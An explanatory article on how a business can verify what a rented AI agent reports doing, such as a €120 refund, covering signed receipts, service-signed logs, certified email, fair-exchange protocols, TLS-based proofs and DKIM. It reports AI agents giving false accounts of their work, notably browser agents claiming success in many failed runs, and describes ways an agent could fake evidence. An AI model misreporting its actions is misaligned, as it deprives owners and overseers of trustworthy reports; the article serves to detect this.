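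The receipts clearly helped in this second test, since accuracy without them was 58.3%. However, in seven of the 13 false alarms, the agent had honestly written that it tried something and failed. Owners want more reports like these, and sending them back for rewriting could discourage agents from writing them. Maxwell argues that an unnecessary retry does little harm compared with a missed fabrication. That holds if the second reply is as honest as the first, which the test did not measure. Maxwell founded Roll Solo, which distributes the system's classifiers, and no outside group helped label the replies.

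The digital signatures improve on NabaOS in one respect, because the shop can check them without holding the key that makes receipts. However, they use Ed25519, which, unlike HMAC, belongs to the group of schemes that the recent cryptographic findings most likely affect. The two systems are hard to compare in other ways, partly because Maxwell describes NabaOS as a runtime that does not check replies against receipts, while Basu treats that check as its main purpose.

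### Genuine receipts that mislead

All three systems depend on the runtime, or a program beside it, to keep accurate records. This is reasonable when the shop runs its own agent and worries about the model's mistakes. If the shop rents the agent, the operator controls both the program that records the calls and the key that signs the receipts, so a valid receipt is only a lasting record of the operator's claim. Moving the key to a separate process keeps it from the model but not from the person who administers the computer. The shop would need either a signing key stored in hardware that the operator cannot read or a receipt from the payment provider, whose key the operator does not have.

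Uncompromised software can also sign a false statement. Maxwell notes that if a tool reports success without doing anything, the receipt will be correctly signed even though the action never happened. NabaOS has the same limit because it compares the agent's claims with the tool's output but cannot check the tool itself. Like K-Veritas, Epistemic Guard misses any action that bypasses it.

An accurately reported action can still be the wrong one. Suppose the agent confuses two orders, sends €120 to the wrong customer and accurately reports what it did. Both NabaOS and Epistemic Guard would pass the report, because the call took place, the provider's reply was genuine and the report matches the receipt. They check the agent's report against its actions, but the shop also needs to check those actions against the original request.

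For that, the bookkeeper needs the original request and the details of the call. Epistemic Guard stores those details in the receipt, so the bookkeeper can read the customer's name and the amount. NabaOS stores only a hash of the details. The bookkeeper could hash the refund that the shop intended, in exactly the same format, and check whether the two hashes match. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, but not who had received the money.

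## Receipts signed by the service that carried out the action

The payment provider made the refund and recorded the card in its own ledger, so it can confirm where the money went. If the provider signs the receipt, rather than the runtime, the shop gets evidence from outside the trust boundary. This also works wherever else an agent has to ask another party to act. A bank can sign for a transfer, a supplier for an order and a mail server for a message.

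*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) turns this idea into a protocol called Sello. Figuera compares it to finding lost keys with an Apple AirTag. The tag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its location in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read. In Sello, the agent takes the place of the tag, and the services it calls take the place of the iPhones.

### From the token to the log

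Before the agent starts work, the shop generates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public one goes into the agent's authorisation token, a signed pass that the agent shows to a service to prove it may act for the shop.

The provider needs that key to encrypt the receipt so that only the shop can read it. There is no directory where it could look the key up, and it can't rely on the agent for it, because a dishonest agent could supply its own key. The token's issuer signs the shop's key along with everything else in the token, so swapping the key invalidates the signature. Figuera found no earlier scheme that attaches an encryption key to a token in this way. But the shop has to trust the issuer, because the issuer decides whose key goes in.

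A refund then goes through these steps:

1. The agent sends the provider the refund request and the token.
2. The provider checks the issuer's signature and takes the shop's key from the token.
3. It makes the refund or refuses to.
4. It writes a receipt and encrypts it with the shop's key.
5. It signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key.
6. It submits the result to a transparency log named in the token. This is a public record that accepts new entries but from which nobody can remove old ones unnoticed.
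7. The log returns a proof that it has included the entry.

The encrypted part holds an identifier for the agent, the type of action, SHA-256 hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and a result ("success", "error" or "denied"). A service can add its own fields. Anyone can read the unencrypted part, which identifies the service key that signed the receipt and includes the address of the log and a hash of the token.

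The hash of the reply helps against a dishonest operator. If the provider answered "refund rejected" and the runtime passed on "refunded", the text on the shop's side would not match the hash. The hash of the request, like the one in NabaOS, doesn't reveal the amount or the recipient, but a provider could put both in the optional fields.

Sello has no separate nonce. A fresh token for each refund would serve the same purpose, since every receipt includes the token's hash. If one token covers a month of refunds, the bookkeeper has to tell them apart by the order number inside the hashed request.

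### What the shop checks

To find its receipts, the shop hashes the token and asks the log for every entry with that hash. It confirms that each entry names the log that returned it, and checks the proof of inclusion. Then it looks up the provider's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the receipt. The shop disregards any entry that fails one of these checks.

The registry is a file, signed by one trusted operator, that lists services and their keys. Figuera calls it a stopgap. It also lists keys that services have withdrawn, for example after a theft. A thief can put any date on a forged receipt, so Sello relies on the time the log added the entry and rejects receipts logged after the key was withdrawn. It still accepts forgeries logged between the theft and the withdrawal.

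Sello's storage and computing demands are unlikely to stop anyone from using it. Each complete receipt is 467 bytes, regardless of the request's size. On an ordinary laptop, Figuera measured a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. The measurements used a simulated log on the same machine, so they exclude the network delay of reaching a real one. However, the agent doesn't have to wait for that step, because a service can respond first and submit the receipt afterwards.

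Like Epistemic Guard, Sello signs with Ed25519, which the recent cryptographic findings may have weakened, and its encryption method, X25519, is based on the same curve. Because the receipts stay in a public log, a future break of the encryption would expose old receipts as well as new ones.

### Dishonest and absent services

Figuera assumes an attacker who controls the agent, the operator's computers and the network they use, but doesn't have any service's signing key or the owner's private key. Figuera also assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest.

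If the payment provider colludes with the operator, it can sign a receipt for a refund that never took place, and no one could tell from the receipt alone. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from different services as an extra precaution, not a guarantee. A real action that involves several services should leave a receipt from each, so a receipt that no other service backs up is suspect. This could work for the replacement coffee machine, which involves a warehouse and a carrier. It helps little with the refund, because the payment provider may be the only service that the agent calls.

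A service can also encrypt and sign a real event again and publish what looks like a second event. The owner is supposed to treat receipts as one event if they share the service key, the token, the type of action, both hashes and the time to the nearest second. Figuera concedes that this rule doesn't catch every replay.

An agent that bypasses the participating services leaves no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. The log might also fail to return a receipt it holds. Figuera sketches a remedy in which certain services would issue a receipt every few seconds, whether or not the agent called them, so that a gap would stand out. But the operator could block those messages too, and nobody has built such a system.

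The larger difficulty is that no service issues Sello receipts as of 2026, according to Figuera, who admits that services have no reason to start. They might if regulators required it, if payment systems settled only with services that issue receipts, or if customers paid more for services that do. Regulation in its current form looks like the weakest of these incentives. The logging duties Figuera cites from the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, so they would apply to the shop before its payment provider. A payment system could create a more direct incentive by making receipts a condition of getting paid.

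### Other designs for agent receipts

Figuera compares Sello with seven other designs. One of them, from Farley's *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), records decisions to allow or refuse a tool call. The last four columns of the table below give Figuera's scores.

| Design | Who signs | Called service signs | Encrypted to the owner | Public log | Owner can look receipts up |
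|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The agent's platform | No | No | No | No |
| Signet | Software between agent and tool, and the tool server | No | Partly | No | No |
| Pipelock | A mediator that the operator runs | No | No | No | No |
| Agent Passport System | The agent | No | No | No | No |
| Farley's draft | Whoever runs a proxy in front of the tool | No | No | No | No |
| AgentROA | A gateway that the operator runs | No | No | Yes | No |
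| Attested Intelligence | A portal on the operator's side | No | No | Partly | No |
| Sello | The service | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The four properties are Sello's own design goals, so its perfect score is expected. Signet's score looks too low, because by Figuera's own description a tool server signs Signet's response receipts with the server's own key, which seems to satisfy the first property. The second column is more useful to a shop than the scores. It shows that in five of the seven rival designs, the agent or the operator's side holds the signing key, so a shop that rents its agent would again be relying on the operator's word.

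Several people are trying to standardise such receipts through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can post an Internet-Draft there. According to the standard notice on Farley's draft, Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and people should cite them only as work in progress.

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) adapts the work of SCITT, an IETF group that deals with signed and logged statements about supply chains. It is intended for the standards track, and its August version expires on 16 February 2027. Farley's latest version is also from August and expires on 2 March. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), which expires on 17 February, links receipts in a chain, much as K-Veritas does.

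In *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls* (xkumakichi, 2026), agents produce the receipts and the caller can add a second signature. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs before the agent acts, so the receipt shows what the agent was allowed to do but cannot show that the agent did it. Both drafts date from June and expire in December 2026 unless renewed. The April version of *AgentLedger PoB* (Dembowski, 2026) reached its expiry date on 22 October.

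The drafts by Farley, Sahu, xkumakichi and Nelson are informational, so they would not become standards even if the IETF published them. For now, a shop has no standard for agent receipts to ask its payment provider to follow.

### Certified email in Italy

Receipts from the receiving side are routine in older systems unrelated to AI. One example is certified email, or PEC (*posta elettronica certificata*), in Italy, where public bodies, companies and professionals must have a PEC mailbox. Italy had 16.2 million active PEC mailboxes in December 2024, according to *Certified Electronic Mail (PEC)*, a web page by AgID, the country's digital agency. In *Il successo della PEC* (2024), the provider Aruba PEC quotes official figures of 2.5 billion messages for the end of 2023.

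Suppose that the shop's agent has to notify an Italian supplier, before a deadline, that it is returning a batch of faulty coffee machines. It writes an ordinary email and sends it from the shop's PEC mailbox. The shop's mail provider and the supplier's then exchange signed messages, which Petrucci, Gennai and colleagues (2011), in *La Posta Elettronica Certificata*, specify in English:

| Signed message | Who signs | What it shows |
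|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The sender's provider | The provider has checked the message and taken charge of it |
| Hand-over | The recipient's provider | It has received the message and is now responsible for delivering it |
| Delivery | The recipient's provider | The message is in the recipient's mailbox |
| Delay | The sender's provider | Neither a hand-over nor a delivery notice has arrived after 12 hours, and again after 24 |

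The hand-over notice goes only to the other provider and the rest go to the sender, so the shop gets two receipts if all goes well. The Mantova chamber of commerce compares the acceptance receipt to a postmark and the signed delivery attestation to the return slip of a registered letter.

An acceptance receipt shows only that the message left, so an agent cannot use it to prove delivery. A bookkeeper can tell it from a delivery receipt because each receipt states its type in a header. The receipts also include the original message and its attachments, so the bookkeeper can read exactly what the provider delivered, whereas a paper return slip proves only that an envelope arrived.

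The delivery receipt doesn't show that anyone read the message. This matters less in Italy, where AgID states that a message counts as delivered whether or not the recipient opens the mailbox, so the supplier can't escape the deadline by ignoring its mail. But the shop needs a reply if it has to know that the supplier has agreed to take the machines back. The receipt also doesn't show that what the message says is true. If the agent writes to a customer "we have refunded your €120", PEC can prove that this sentence arrived, but not that the refund was made.

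Because the providers sign the receipts, ordinary users don't need their own keys. Petrucci and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, the protection doesn't extend all the way from sender to recipient. The IETF published their text as a description of an existing system after its reviewers failed to reach a consensus on it.

### Registered delivery under EU law

The EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services (eIDAS) covers a broader group of systems, called electronic registered delivery services. Under the definition the European Commission reproduces, these services transmit data between parties, protect it against loss and alteration, and provide evidence of how they handled it, including proof that the data was sent and received.

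A court cannot reject evidence from a registered delivery service merely because it is electronic or because the service lacks the higher, "qualified" status. If the service is qualified, the court must also presume that the data are intact, that the identified sender sent them, that the identified addressee received them, and that the stated dates and times are accurate, under *Chapter III Trust Services*, the copy of these rules that remains in UK law. A supplier who says that the shop's notice came late would then have to produce evidence that the time on the receipt is wrong.

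*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1944* (2025) gives the presumption about identity a basis by setting out checks that a provider can follow to show that it complies. The provider must establish who the recipient is with "a very high level of confidence", for example in person or through the EU's digital identity wallet. It must also issue evidence of each delivery event, archive that evidence or a digest of it, and keep its signing key inside a certified device.

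The regulation also allows automated senders, which can identify themselves with a certificate registered in advance. An agent could send the shop's notices this way, and the evidence would name the shop as the sender. That helps the shop show its supplier that the notice came from the right company, but it doesn't help the shop find out whether an employee or the agent decided to send it.

PEC has legal force in Italy but doesn't count as qualified under EU law. Intesa's *REM certified email* attributes this to how PEC mailboxes are opened, which requires the holder's personal details but no strong identity check. Intesa sells REM, the successor to PEC, so it has an interest in stressing the difference, but the emphasis on identity in the EU regulation, eIDAS, supports its explanation. A 2018 Italian decree called for bringing PEC into line with eIDAS, and AgID's *REM Services* (2024) sets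 out criteria for adopting the European standard.

### The message without the receipt

Companies that exchange orders and invoices by computer also use signed delivery notices. In AS2, a common protocol for these exchanges, the recipient's software returns a notice that contains a hash of the file it received and is signed with the recipient's key. If the hash matches the sender's, the recipient's system has received exactly the file that was sent. The notice doesn't commit the recipient to fulfilling an order in the file.

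In PEC, a mail provider signs for delivery whether or not the recipient agrees, but in AS2 the recipient signs and could take the file without ever sending the notice. Cryptographers study this as the fair-exchange problem, in which two parties who don't trust each other want to swap items so that neither ends up with both. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) uses a definition of certified electronic mail in which the recipient gets the message if and only if the sender gets a receipt for its contents.

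No protocol between the two parties alone can achieve this if each item arrives all at once. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved it in 1980, and *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, sets out the argument. Suppose such a protocol exists for a shop with a message and a supplier with a receipt.

1. The protocol has to end, so there is a first round, n, after which the shop has a usable receipt. After round n − 1 it doesn't have one.
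2. The supplier doesn't trust the shop, so it takes part in round n only if it already has the message. It must have obtained the message in some earlier round n′ < n.
3. The supplier can therefore stop after round n′ with the message in hand, while the shop has no receipt.
4. That outcome is unfair, so the protocol wasn't fair after all.

Slow networks make the problem harder, since a shop that is still waiting can't tell a slow supplier from one that has stopped taking part. But the problem remains even when delays have a known limit. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for these synchronous networks, where a solution still needs some participant that everyone trusts beforehand.

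Even and colleagues get around this problem for contracts by having the items arrive gradually instead of all at once. Each side holds pairs of secrets, and any complete pair counts as its signature. Each first gives the other one secret from every pair, using a method that keeps the giver from learning which one the other received. They then take turns revealing all the secrets one bit at a time. A cheat who sends false bits doesn't know which secrets the other side can already check, so the chance of going undetected falls exponentially as the number of pairs grows. A party that stops early gains little, because the other can work out the missing bits with about twice the computing effort that the party that stopped would need.

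This gradual exchange requires both sides to have similar computing power, which a small shop and a large payment company do not have. It also suits signatures better than money, because it would be impractical to pay €120 in many tiny instalments and wait for a fragment of the receipt after each one.

### A third party for disputes only

The simplest remedy is a trusted third party that receives both sides' items, checks them and passes them on. PEC comes close to this, with the two mail providers sharing the role. But the third party has to handle every exchange, including the great majority in which nobody cheats.

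N. Asokan's thesis, *Fairness in Electronic Commerce*, develops the optimistic approach, which is now the usual alternative. The two parties deal with each other directly, and the third party comes in only if they cheat or disagree (Schunter, *Optimistic Fair Exchange*, 2000).

Pagnia and colleagues describe a way to do this with the notice to the supplier. The shop encrypts the notice with a random key, encrypts that key with the third party's public key, then signs the package and sends it. The supplier can't read the notice yet, so it gains nothing by abandoning the exchange. It returns a signed receipt for the package, and the shop replies with the random key. If the shop withholds the key, the supplier takes the package and the receipt to the third party, which decrypts the key for the supplier and forwards the receipt to the shop.

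The shop might have locked up a useless key. The third party would discover this on opening the package, and the shop's signature on it would prove that the shop was at fault. Asokan calls an exchange strongly fair if neither party can gain an advantage while the protocol runs, and weakly fair if an honest party at least gets evidence for a later dispute. Pagnia and colleagues doubted that weak fairness was very useful, since in most countries it was unclear what proof a court would accept. EU rules on registered delivery have since partly clarified this within the EU.

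The third party must also keep its records safe and eventually answer every request, even if years pass without a dispute. Both sides must know what it will do, so that it can't secretly favor one of them. It must also be able to judge the items. Checking a signature is easy, but a third party that sees only data can't tell whether a parcel contains a coffee machine.

### Applying this to the €120 refund

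The shop instructs the payment provider to refund €120 and wants a signed receipt in return. It can't use the locked key from the previous example, because the provider has to read the instruction to carry it out. The shop therefore has to send the instruction before it has the receipt. If no receipt arrives, the provider may have refused, may be slow, or may have made the refund without signing a receipt. Sello doesn't remove this uncertainty, since the provider can pay the customer, answer the agent and then fail to submit the receipt.

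The shop needs someone who can supply a substitute for a missing signature. Pagnia and colleagues mention a solution for contracts, in which the third party may issue a replacement as long as everyone accepts it as valid. For the refund, the natural third party is an institution that can see the payment, such as the customer's bank. The shop and the provider would have to agree that its confirmation counts before the agent sends the request, because afterwards a provider with something to hide has no reason to agree. Pagnia and colleagues also have the two parties name their third party in advance.

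Reversing the payment would also restore fairness. Pagnia and colleagues recommend that the owner of a revocable item send it first, because the third party can take it back if the other side doesn't deliver. That makes sense when a customer pays for goods that never come, but reversing the payment here would take €120 from a customer who has done nothing wrong, just because the provider failed to send the shop a receipt.

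The customer could also falsely claim that the €120 never came. The shop doesn't need the customer's signature to answer this, because the customer's bank records the credit whether or not the customer acknowledges it. The bank is an intermediary, much like a PEC provider between a sender and a recipient.

Collusion between the provider and the operator is harder to deal with. If the operator shares its fee for each completed refund with the provider, the two can give the shop a valid receipt, on time and for the right amount, while the customer gets nothing. Because the shop has its receipt, it has no reason to call in the third party until the customer asks where the money is.

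## Checking the result when a service issues no receipt

Most payment providers, carriers and suppliers don't sign receipts for their customers, but they keep records that customers can look up. The bookkeeper can log in to the payment provider's website and see whether the €120 refund is there.

### Looking up the refund

The bookkeeper should log in with an account and a computer that the agent can't reach. The browser checks the provider's certificate, so the page comes from the provider and the agent can't change it on the way. The bookkeeper then knows whether the provider has recorded the refund, but an auditor has to log in too or take the bookkeeper's word for it.

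Developers test agents in the same way. In January 2026 guidance, Anthropic distinguishes an agent's message that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, built CRMAgentBench, a benchmark that inspects business records after the conversation ends. Salesforce also recommends looking for changes that should not have happened, such as a second refund. Similarly, NabaOS fetches the web pages that an outside agent cites.

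The agent must not be able to edit the record used to check the result. If the agent has write access to the shop's order system, it can mark order 5518 as refunded without paying anyone. The payment provider's ledger is better evidence because the agent can add a refund to it only by issuing that refund.

Searching the ledger for €120 and the customer's name could turn up the refund from March. Asking the agent for the refund number doesn't help, since the agent could give the one from March. If the provider has a field for a customer reference, the shop can create a new reference before the job starts and tell the agent to attach it. The reference then works like a nonce. The bookkeeper still has to compare the amount and the card, and check the full list of refunds for a second one without the reference.

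### When to look

A check that comes too early can give the wrong answer. A developer who tests browser agents published an example in which an agent had to log in to a practice website. Success meant that a "Logout" link had replaced the "Login" link. The agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, entered the name and password and clicked Login. It correctly took the Logout link as a sign of success, but then clicked it and logged itself out. The Login link came back, and the agent reported that this link indicated a successful login.

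The agent failed but reported success in 34 of 89 runs. The developer's software caught these failures because it inspected the page after the agent had stopped, using a test that the developer had set beforehand and never shown to the agent. If the software had inspected the page one click earlier, it would have counted the run described above as a success.

Two other models always completed the login, but on three other tasks they falsely reported success in 91 of 120 runs and never reported a failure. One person ran these tests on a few simple tasks, so the rates may not hold for other work. When the developer cut off the session halfway through the login, one of the models reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs, so agents may be better at noticing obvious failures.

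The bookkeeper should check the refund once the agent has finished and can no longer act on the account. Even then it may be too soon, because a provider usually accepts a refund first and moves the money later, and the customer's bank may take days to credit the card. Until then the refund is pending and can still fail, for example because the customer has closed the account. A page that reads "refund accepted" confirms only that the request reached the provider and passed its first checks. The refund has settled when the money has passed from the provider to the customer's bank.

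The check needs "not yet known" as a possible answer alongside "done" and "failed". If the bookkeeper counts a pending refund as done, the customer may never get the money, and counting it as failed may lead the shop to pay twice. A missing entry is also ambiguous, because some websites are slow to show new ones. The bookkeeper can set a date to look again and have the agent retry only after the provider confirms that the first refund failed.

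### Screenshots and saved pages

Sometimes the bookkeeper can't log in to the payment provider to check a refund. The shop may rent its agent from an operator that uses its own account there, and sharing that account's password would also expose other shops' refunds. The operator could send a screenshot of the refund page instead, but screenshots are easy to forge, as Zhang, Maram and colleagues note in *DECO* (2019).

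Whoever controls the browser can change "rejected" to "refunded" in a web page's text before taking a screenshot. The screenshot will show no traces of editing because the image itself was never edited. An agent that writes code could also build a copy of the whole page. Saved pages are no better as evidence, since anyone can edit the file later.

Genuine screenshots can also mislead. If the agent in the login test had taken one right after clicking Login, it would have shown a real logged-in page, even though the agent logged out moments later. Screenshots are still useful for spotting honest mistakes, such as a wrong amount, when nobody has a reason to forge them.

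### Why a recording of the connection is no better

Websites encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind addresses that start with "https". Because of how TLS protects data, a recording the operator made of the encrypted data sent by the provider's website would not work as proof.

When a browser connects, the website signs its part of a key exchange, which shows that the browser has reached the right website. The two sides then calculate shared secret keys. After that, the website signs nothing more and protects its data with message authentication codes made with a shared key. The browser can use a code to verify that data came from the website, but the code doesn't prove this to an outsider, because whoever operates the browser has the same key and could have made the code. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes faking a whole transcript in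 this way as trivial.

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't solve this on its own. Zhang and colleagues consider a design in which the customer proves that the recorded data decrypt to a certain page and that all the tags are correct. They reject it because the customer could have written and encrypted the page themselves. An extension called TLS-N would let websites sign the pages they send, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, points out that every website would have to upgrade.

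### Splitting the key with a second party

TLSNotary and DECO let a customer prove what a website sent without the website's help. In both systems, a second party, which can be the shop, joins the customer's side of the connection and holds part of the key until the customer can no longer change the data.

The agent makes the refund in the usual way. Afterwards, the operator and the shop fetch the refund's status page together. (Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for requests that are safe to repeat, which reading a page is and making a refund isn't.) In one of DECO's versions, this takes eight steps:

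1. The operator contacts the provider's website and receives its certificate and its signed public value for the key exchange. The operator passes both to the shop, which checks them.
2. The shop and the operator each choose a secret number and calculate a public value from it. The operator combines the two public values and sends the result to the website.
3. The website calculates the shared secret. The shop and the operator can each calculate only a part of it.
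4. From these parts, the shop and the operator jointly derive shares of the authentication key, without showing each other their parts.
5. They jointly calculate the tag for the request, and the operator sends the request.
6. The website returns the status page, encrypted and tagged.
7. The operator gives the shop the encrypted page and the operator's own key share.
8. The shop reveals its key share. The operator checks the tag and shows the shop the page, or part of it.

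This example uses small numbers to show how steps 2 and 3 work. DECO adds points on an elliptic curve, but the example uses an older form of the same exchange, which works with remainders, here after division by 23. The website's secret is 6, and its public value is the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8. The operator's secret is 4, which gives a public value of 4, and the shop's secret is 3, which gives 10. The operator multiplies 4 by 10 and sends the remainder, 17. The website raises 17 to the 6th power and gets 12. The operator raises the website's 8 to the 4th power and gets 2, while the shop raises it to the 3rd power and gets 6. Since 2 × 6 = 12, the operator and the shop can together compute the number the website got. With numbers of realistic size, neither can find it alone.

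In step 7, the operator has only one share of the key, so it can't make a valid tag for a fake page. After step 8 it has the whole key, but by then the shop already has the encrypted page. The operator must also hand over its key share in step 7, because with some ciphers someone can find a second key that decrypts the same data to a different message.

The security proof for DECO assumes that nobody can compute the secrets from the public values. Zhang and colleagues implemented DECO with a 256-bit elliptic curve, the size that the recent cryptographic findings most likely affect.

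The operator can show the shop one line of the page and hide the rest, such as other shops' refunds. Zhang and colleagues found that this allows a new kind of cheating, because a fragment may mean something else out of context. The words "refund succeeded" are evidence if they appear in the provider's status field, but not if they appear in a note that the agent typed on the same page. Their remedy is to also prove that the fragment comes from the expected place in the page's structure.

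### Cost and speed

The joint calculations require far more data than the page itself. TLSNotary's software uploads about 30 MB before it connects to the website. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives average times from May for a request of 1 KB and a reply of 2 KB. The last column is for a faster design in which the second party relays the traffic.

| Connection | Split key | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
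| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

On a slow 5 Mbps line, the upload alone takes about 52 seconds. Long distances also slow the split-key method, because the two parties exchange messages about 40 times. Longer pages take more time if the operator wants to hide part of them. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) explains that if the shop may see the whole page, the operator can hand over a key instead of a proof, and the page's length then hardly affects the time.

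TLSNotary works only with TLS 1.2, which nearly all websites still accept. As of May, PSE, the group that develops TLSNotary, had paused work on support for TLS 1.3 and planned a production-ready release for the second half of 2026. A 15-second wait is acceptable for a refund. But the shop would have to install and run unfinished software, so it should first ask the operator for read-only access to the shop's own refunds.

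### Trusting a notary

A shop that can't take part in every check can delegate its role to a notary, which joins the connection and signs a statement about the data. The notary can't read the page or see which website the operator contacted, but it does learn the time, the length of the request and reply, the number of round trips and the type of encryption.

A notary that colludes with the operator can sign for a session that never took place, so the shop shouldn't accept a notary that the operator runs or chooses alone. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which applies these proofs to AI agents, assumes an "honest-but-curious" notary, which follows the protocol but may try to read the data. Zhang and colleagues suggest requiring a majority of several independent parties to agree, so that one dishonest party can't vouch for a fake session by itself.

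The shop also has to check the website's name in the proof. Anyone can register a domain and get a valid certificate for it, so a proof about a website with a similar name would pass every cryptographic check. Even a proof about the right website shows only what the site displayed at that moment. If the refund was still pending then, the proof is not evidence that it was completed.

### Relaying the traffic instead

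In the proxy design, the verifier sits between the operator and the website and forwards their encrypted traffic. The operator has the whole key but can't swap in a different reply, because the verifier kept a copy of the real one. Afterwards, the operator proves in zero knowledge that its key belongs to the connection the verifier forwarded.

The proxy method is faster but requires the verifier to have a secure route to the website. According to TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026), someone who redirects the verifier's connection to a fake server could fool the verifier. The website may also block the verifier if its address belongs to a data centre. TLSNotary recommends the split-key method for financial and legal proofs, and the proxy for less important data or when the user controls the verifier's network. For a €120 refund, the proxy seems good enough if the shop runs it.

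Luo, Jia and colleagues, in *Proxying Is Enough*, studied whether the operator could skip the proof about the key, which would cut the running time by 60% to 90% in common cases. They found that skipping it isn't safe in general, because the usual TLS ciphers let the same encrypted data decrypt to different messages under different keys, so a dishonest customer could sometimes pass off a false reply as genuine. But they proved that ordinary web traffic is safe without the proof, because web replies begin with headers in a fixed format, and a false message would almost never have valid ones. For other traffic, safety depends on the cipher and on whether the customer can change the data on the website during the connection. TLSNotary's proxy mode includes the proof, so it doesn't depend on this result.

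Companies sell all these methods, and others that rely on trusted hardware, under the name "zkTLS". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* calls the name a misnomer for the hardware-based ones, which use no zero-knowledge proofs.

### Signed email as an accidental receipt

A payment provider that issues no signed receipts may still email a confirmation, and its mail server may sign that email. The usual method is DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), which engineers introduced to stop spammers from faking the sender's address. The sending server signs the text and most of the headers, such as the sender and the subject, and publishes its public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, where the receiving server looks it up. The signature stays with the email, so anyone with a copy of the email and the key can check it years later. *KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2019)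 describes this lasting proof as an unintended side effect.

If the €120 refund confirmation arrives in a mailbox the agent manages, the bookkeeper can use the email's signature to check whether the agent has altered the message. The signature must come from the provider's domain, since the agent could sign with a domain of its own. It should also cover the whole message, because the standard lets servers leave part of the text unsigned, though Specter and colleagues think few do. A failed check doesn't prove forgery, because mailing lists and virus scanners sometimes change emails on the way.

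Journalists have used DKIM for years to check leaked emails. In 2016, WikiLeaks published the signature status of every email in its collection from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In 2025, Bloomberg News applied cryptographic and other checks to thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The checks strongly authenticated only some of them. The reporters found no meaningful evidence of fakery but found signs that somebody had deleted emails. Signatures on the surviving emails can't show what the missing ones contained.

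### Sent, but not necessarily true

A valid signature shows that the domain's mail server sent the message, but the message may still be false. Vumetric's *Phishers Exploit Google Sites and DKIM Replay to Send Signed Emails* (2025) reports that in April 2025, criminals sent fraudulent emails through Google's own systems with valid Google signatures. The signature also stays valid when someone forwards a signed email to recipients the sender never addressed, an abuse that IETF's *DKIM Replay Problem Statement and Scenarios* describes as commonplace.

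*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) describes a planned successor to DKIM that would also sign details of the email's transmission. Clayton and colleagues were still revising the draft in November 2026. A DKIM2 signature still wouldn't prove that an email's contents are true.

The bookkeeper has to consider who wrote the email and what they committed to in it. An email that only acknowledges a refund request can carry as valid a signature as one that confirms the refund is complete. A public mail service signs whatever its users write, so its signature doesn't make a user's claim that a refund is complete any more reliable.

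The signature is better evidence when the task was to send an email. If the agent had to notify a supplier, the supplier's copy can prove that the shop's mail server sent exactly that text. The copy in the shop's "Sent" folder usually has no signature to check, because the server adds it on the way out.

### Why old keys matter

Until 2012, Google and several other companies signed emails with 512-bit RSA keys. Security researcher Zachary Harris showed that anyone could crack such a key within hours on rented computers, and he forged emails from Google's founders (Green, *Ok Google*, 2020). The companies then switched to longer keys. Even a genuine old email is now poor evidence if it was signed with a 512-bit key.

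Old emails can also become impossible to check. When a mail server changes its key, the new public key replaces the old one in the DNS, and the old one is lost unless somebody has saved it. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a project that has collected about a million keys for this reason. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, and saved copies of it let an expert verify a 2015 email in 2020.

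Old signatures authenticate stolen emails, which makes the emails more valuable to thieves and blackmailers. Green therefore wants mail providers to change their keys often and publish the old private keys, so that anyone could forge an old email and its signature would no longer be evidence. *dkim-rotate*, a tool for people who run their own mail servers, uses this method so that signatures stop being usable as evidence within a few days.

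Publishing the private key would protect most people's private mail, but a week later the shop's confirmation would convince nobody. The bookkeeper can check each signature on arrival and save the result, though an outsider would have to trust the bookkeeper's note. Green mentions a stronger option, having a public timestamping service record the email on arrival. The shop could then prove that it had the signed email before the key became public.

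## Timestamps and public logs

A timestamping service can show that the shop had the provider's signed email before the key became public, but only if the service dates documents honestly. A shop could pay the service to backdate the email. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for a way to make false dates hard to produce even when the service and its customer collude.

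### Dating a document when the service may cheat

The simplest timestamping service keeps a copy of every document and the date it arrived. This takes a lot of storage, and the service can read private documents and may lose or damage them. These problems go away if the service receives only a hash of the document and returns the hash and date with its signature. But the service can still sign a false date.

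Haber and Stornetta's first solution makes every certificate depend on the one before it. If the shop's hash y_n is the nth request, the service signs

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n, L_n)

where t_n is the time, id_n identifies the shop and L_n links back to the previous certificate:

L_n = (t_n−1, id_n−1, y_n−1, H(L_n−1))

Each certificate includes a value, L_n, that contains a hash of the previous certificate's value, L_n−1, so each certificate depends on all the earlier ones. Once the next request arrives, the service tells the shop who sent it.

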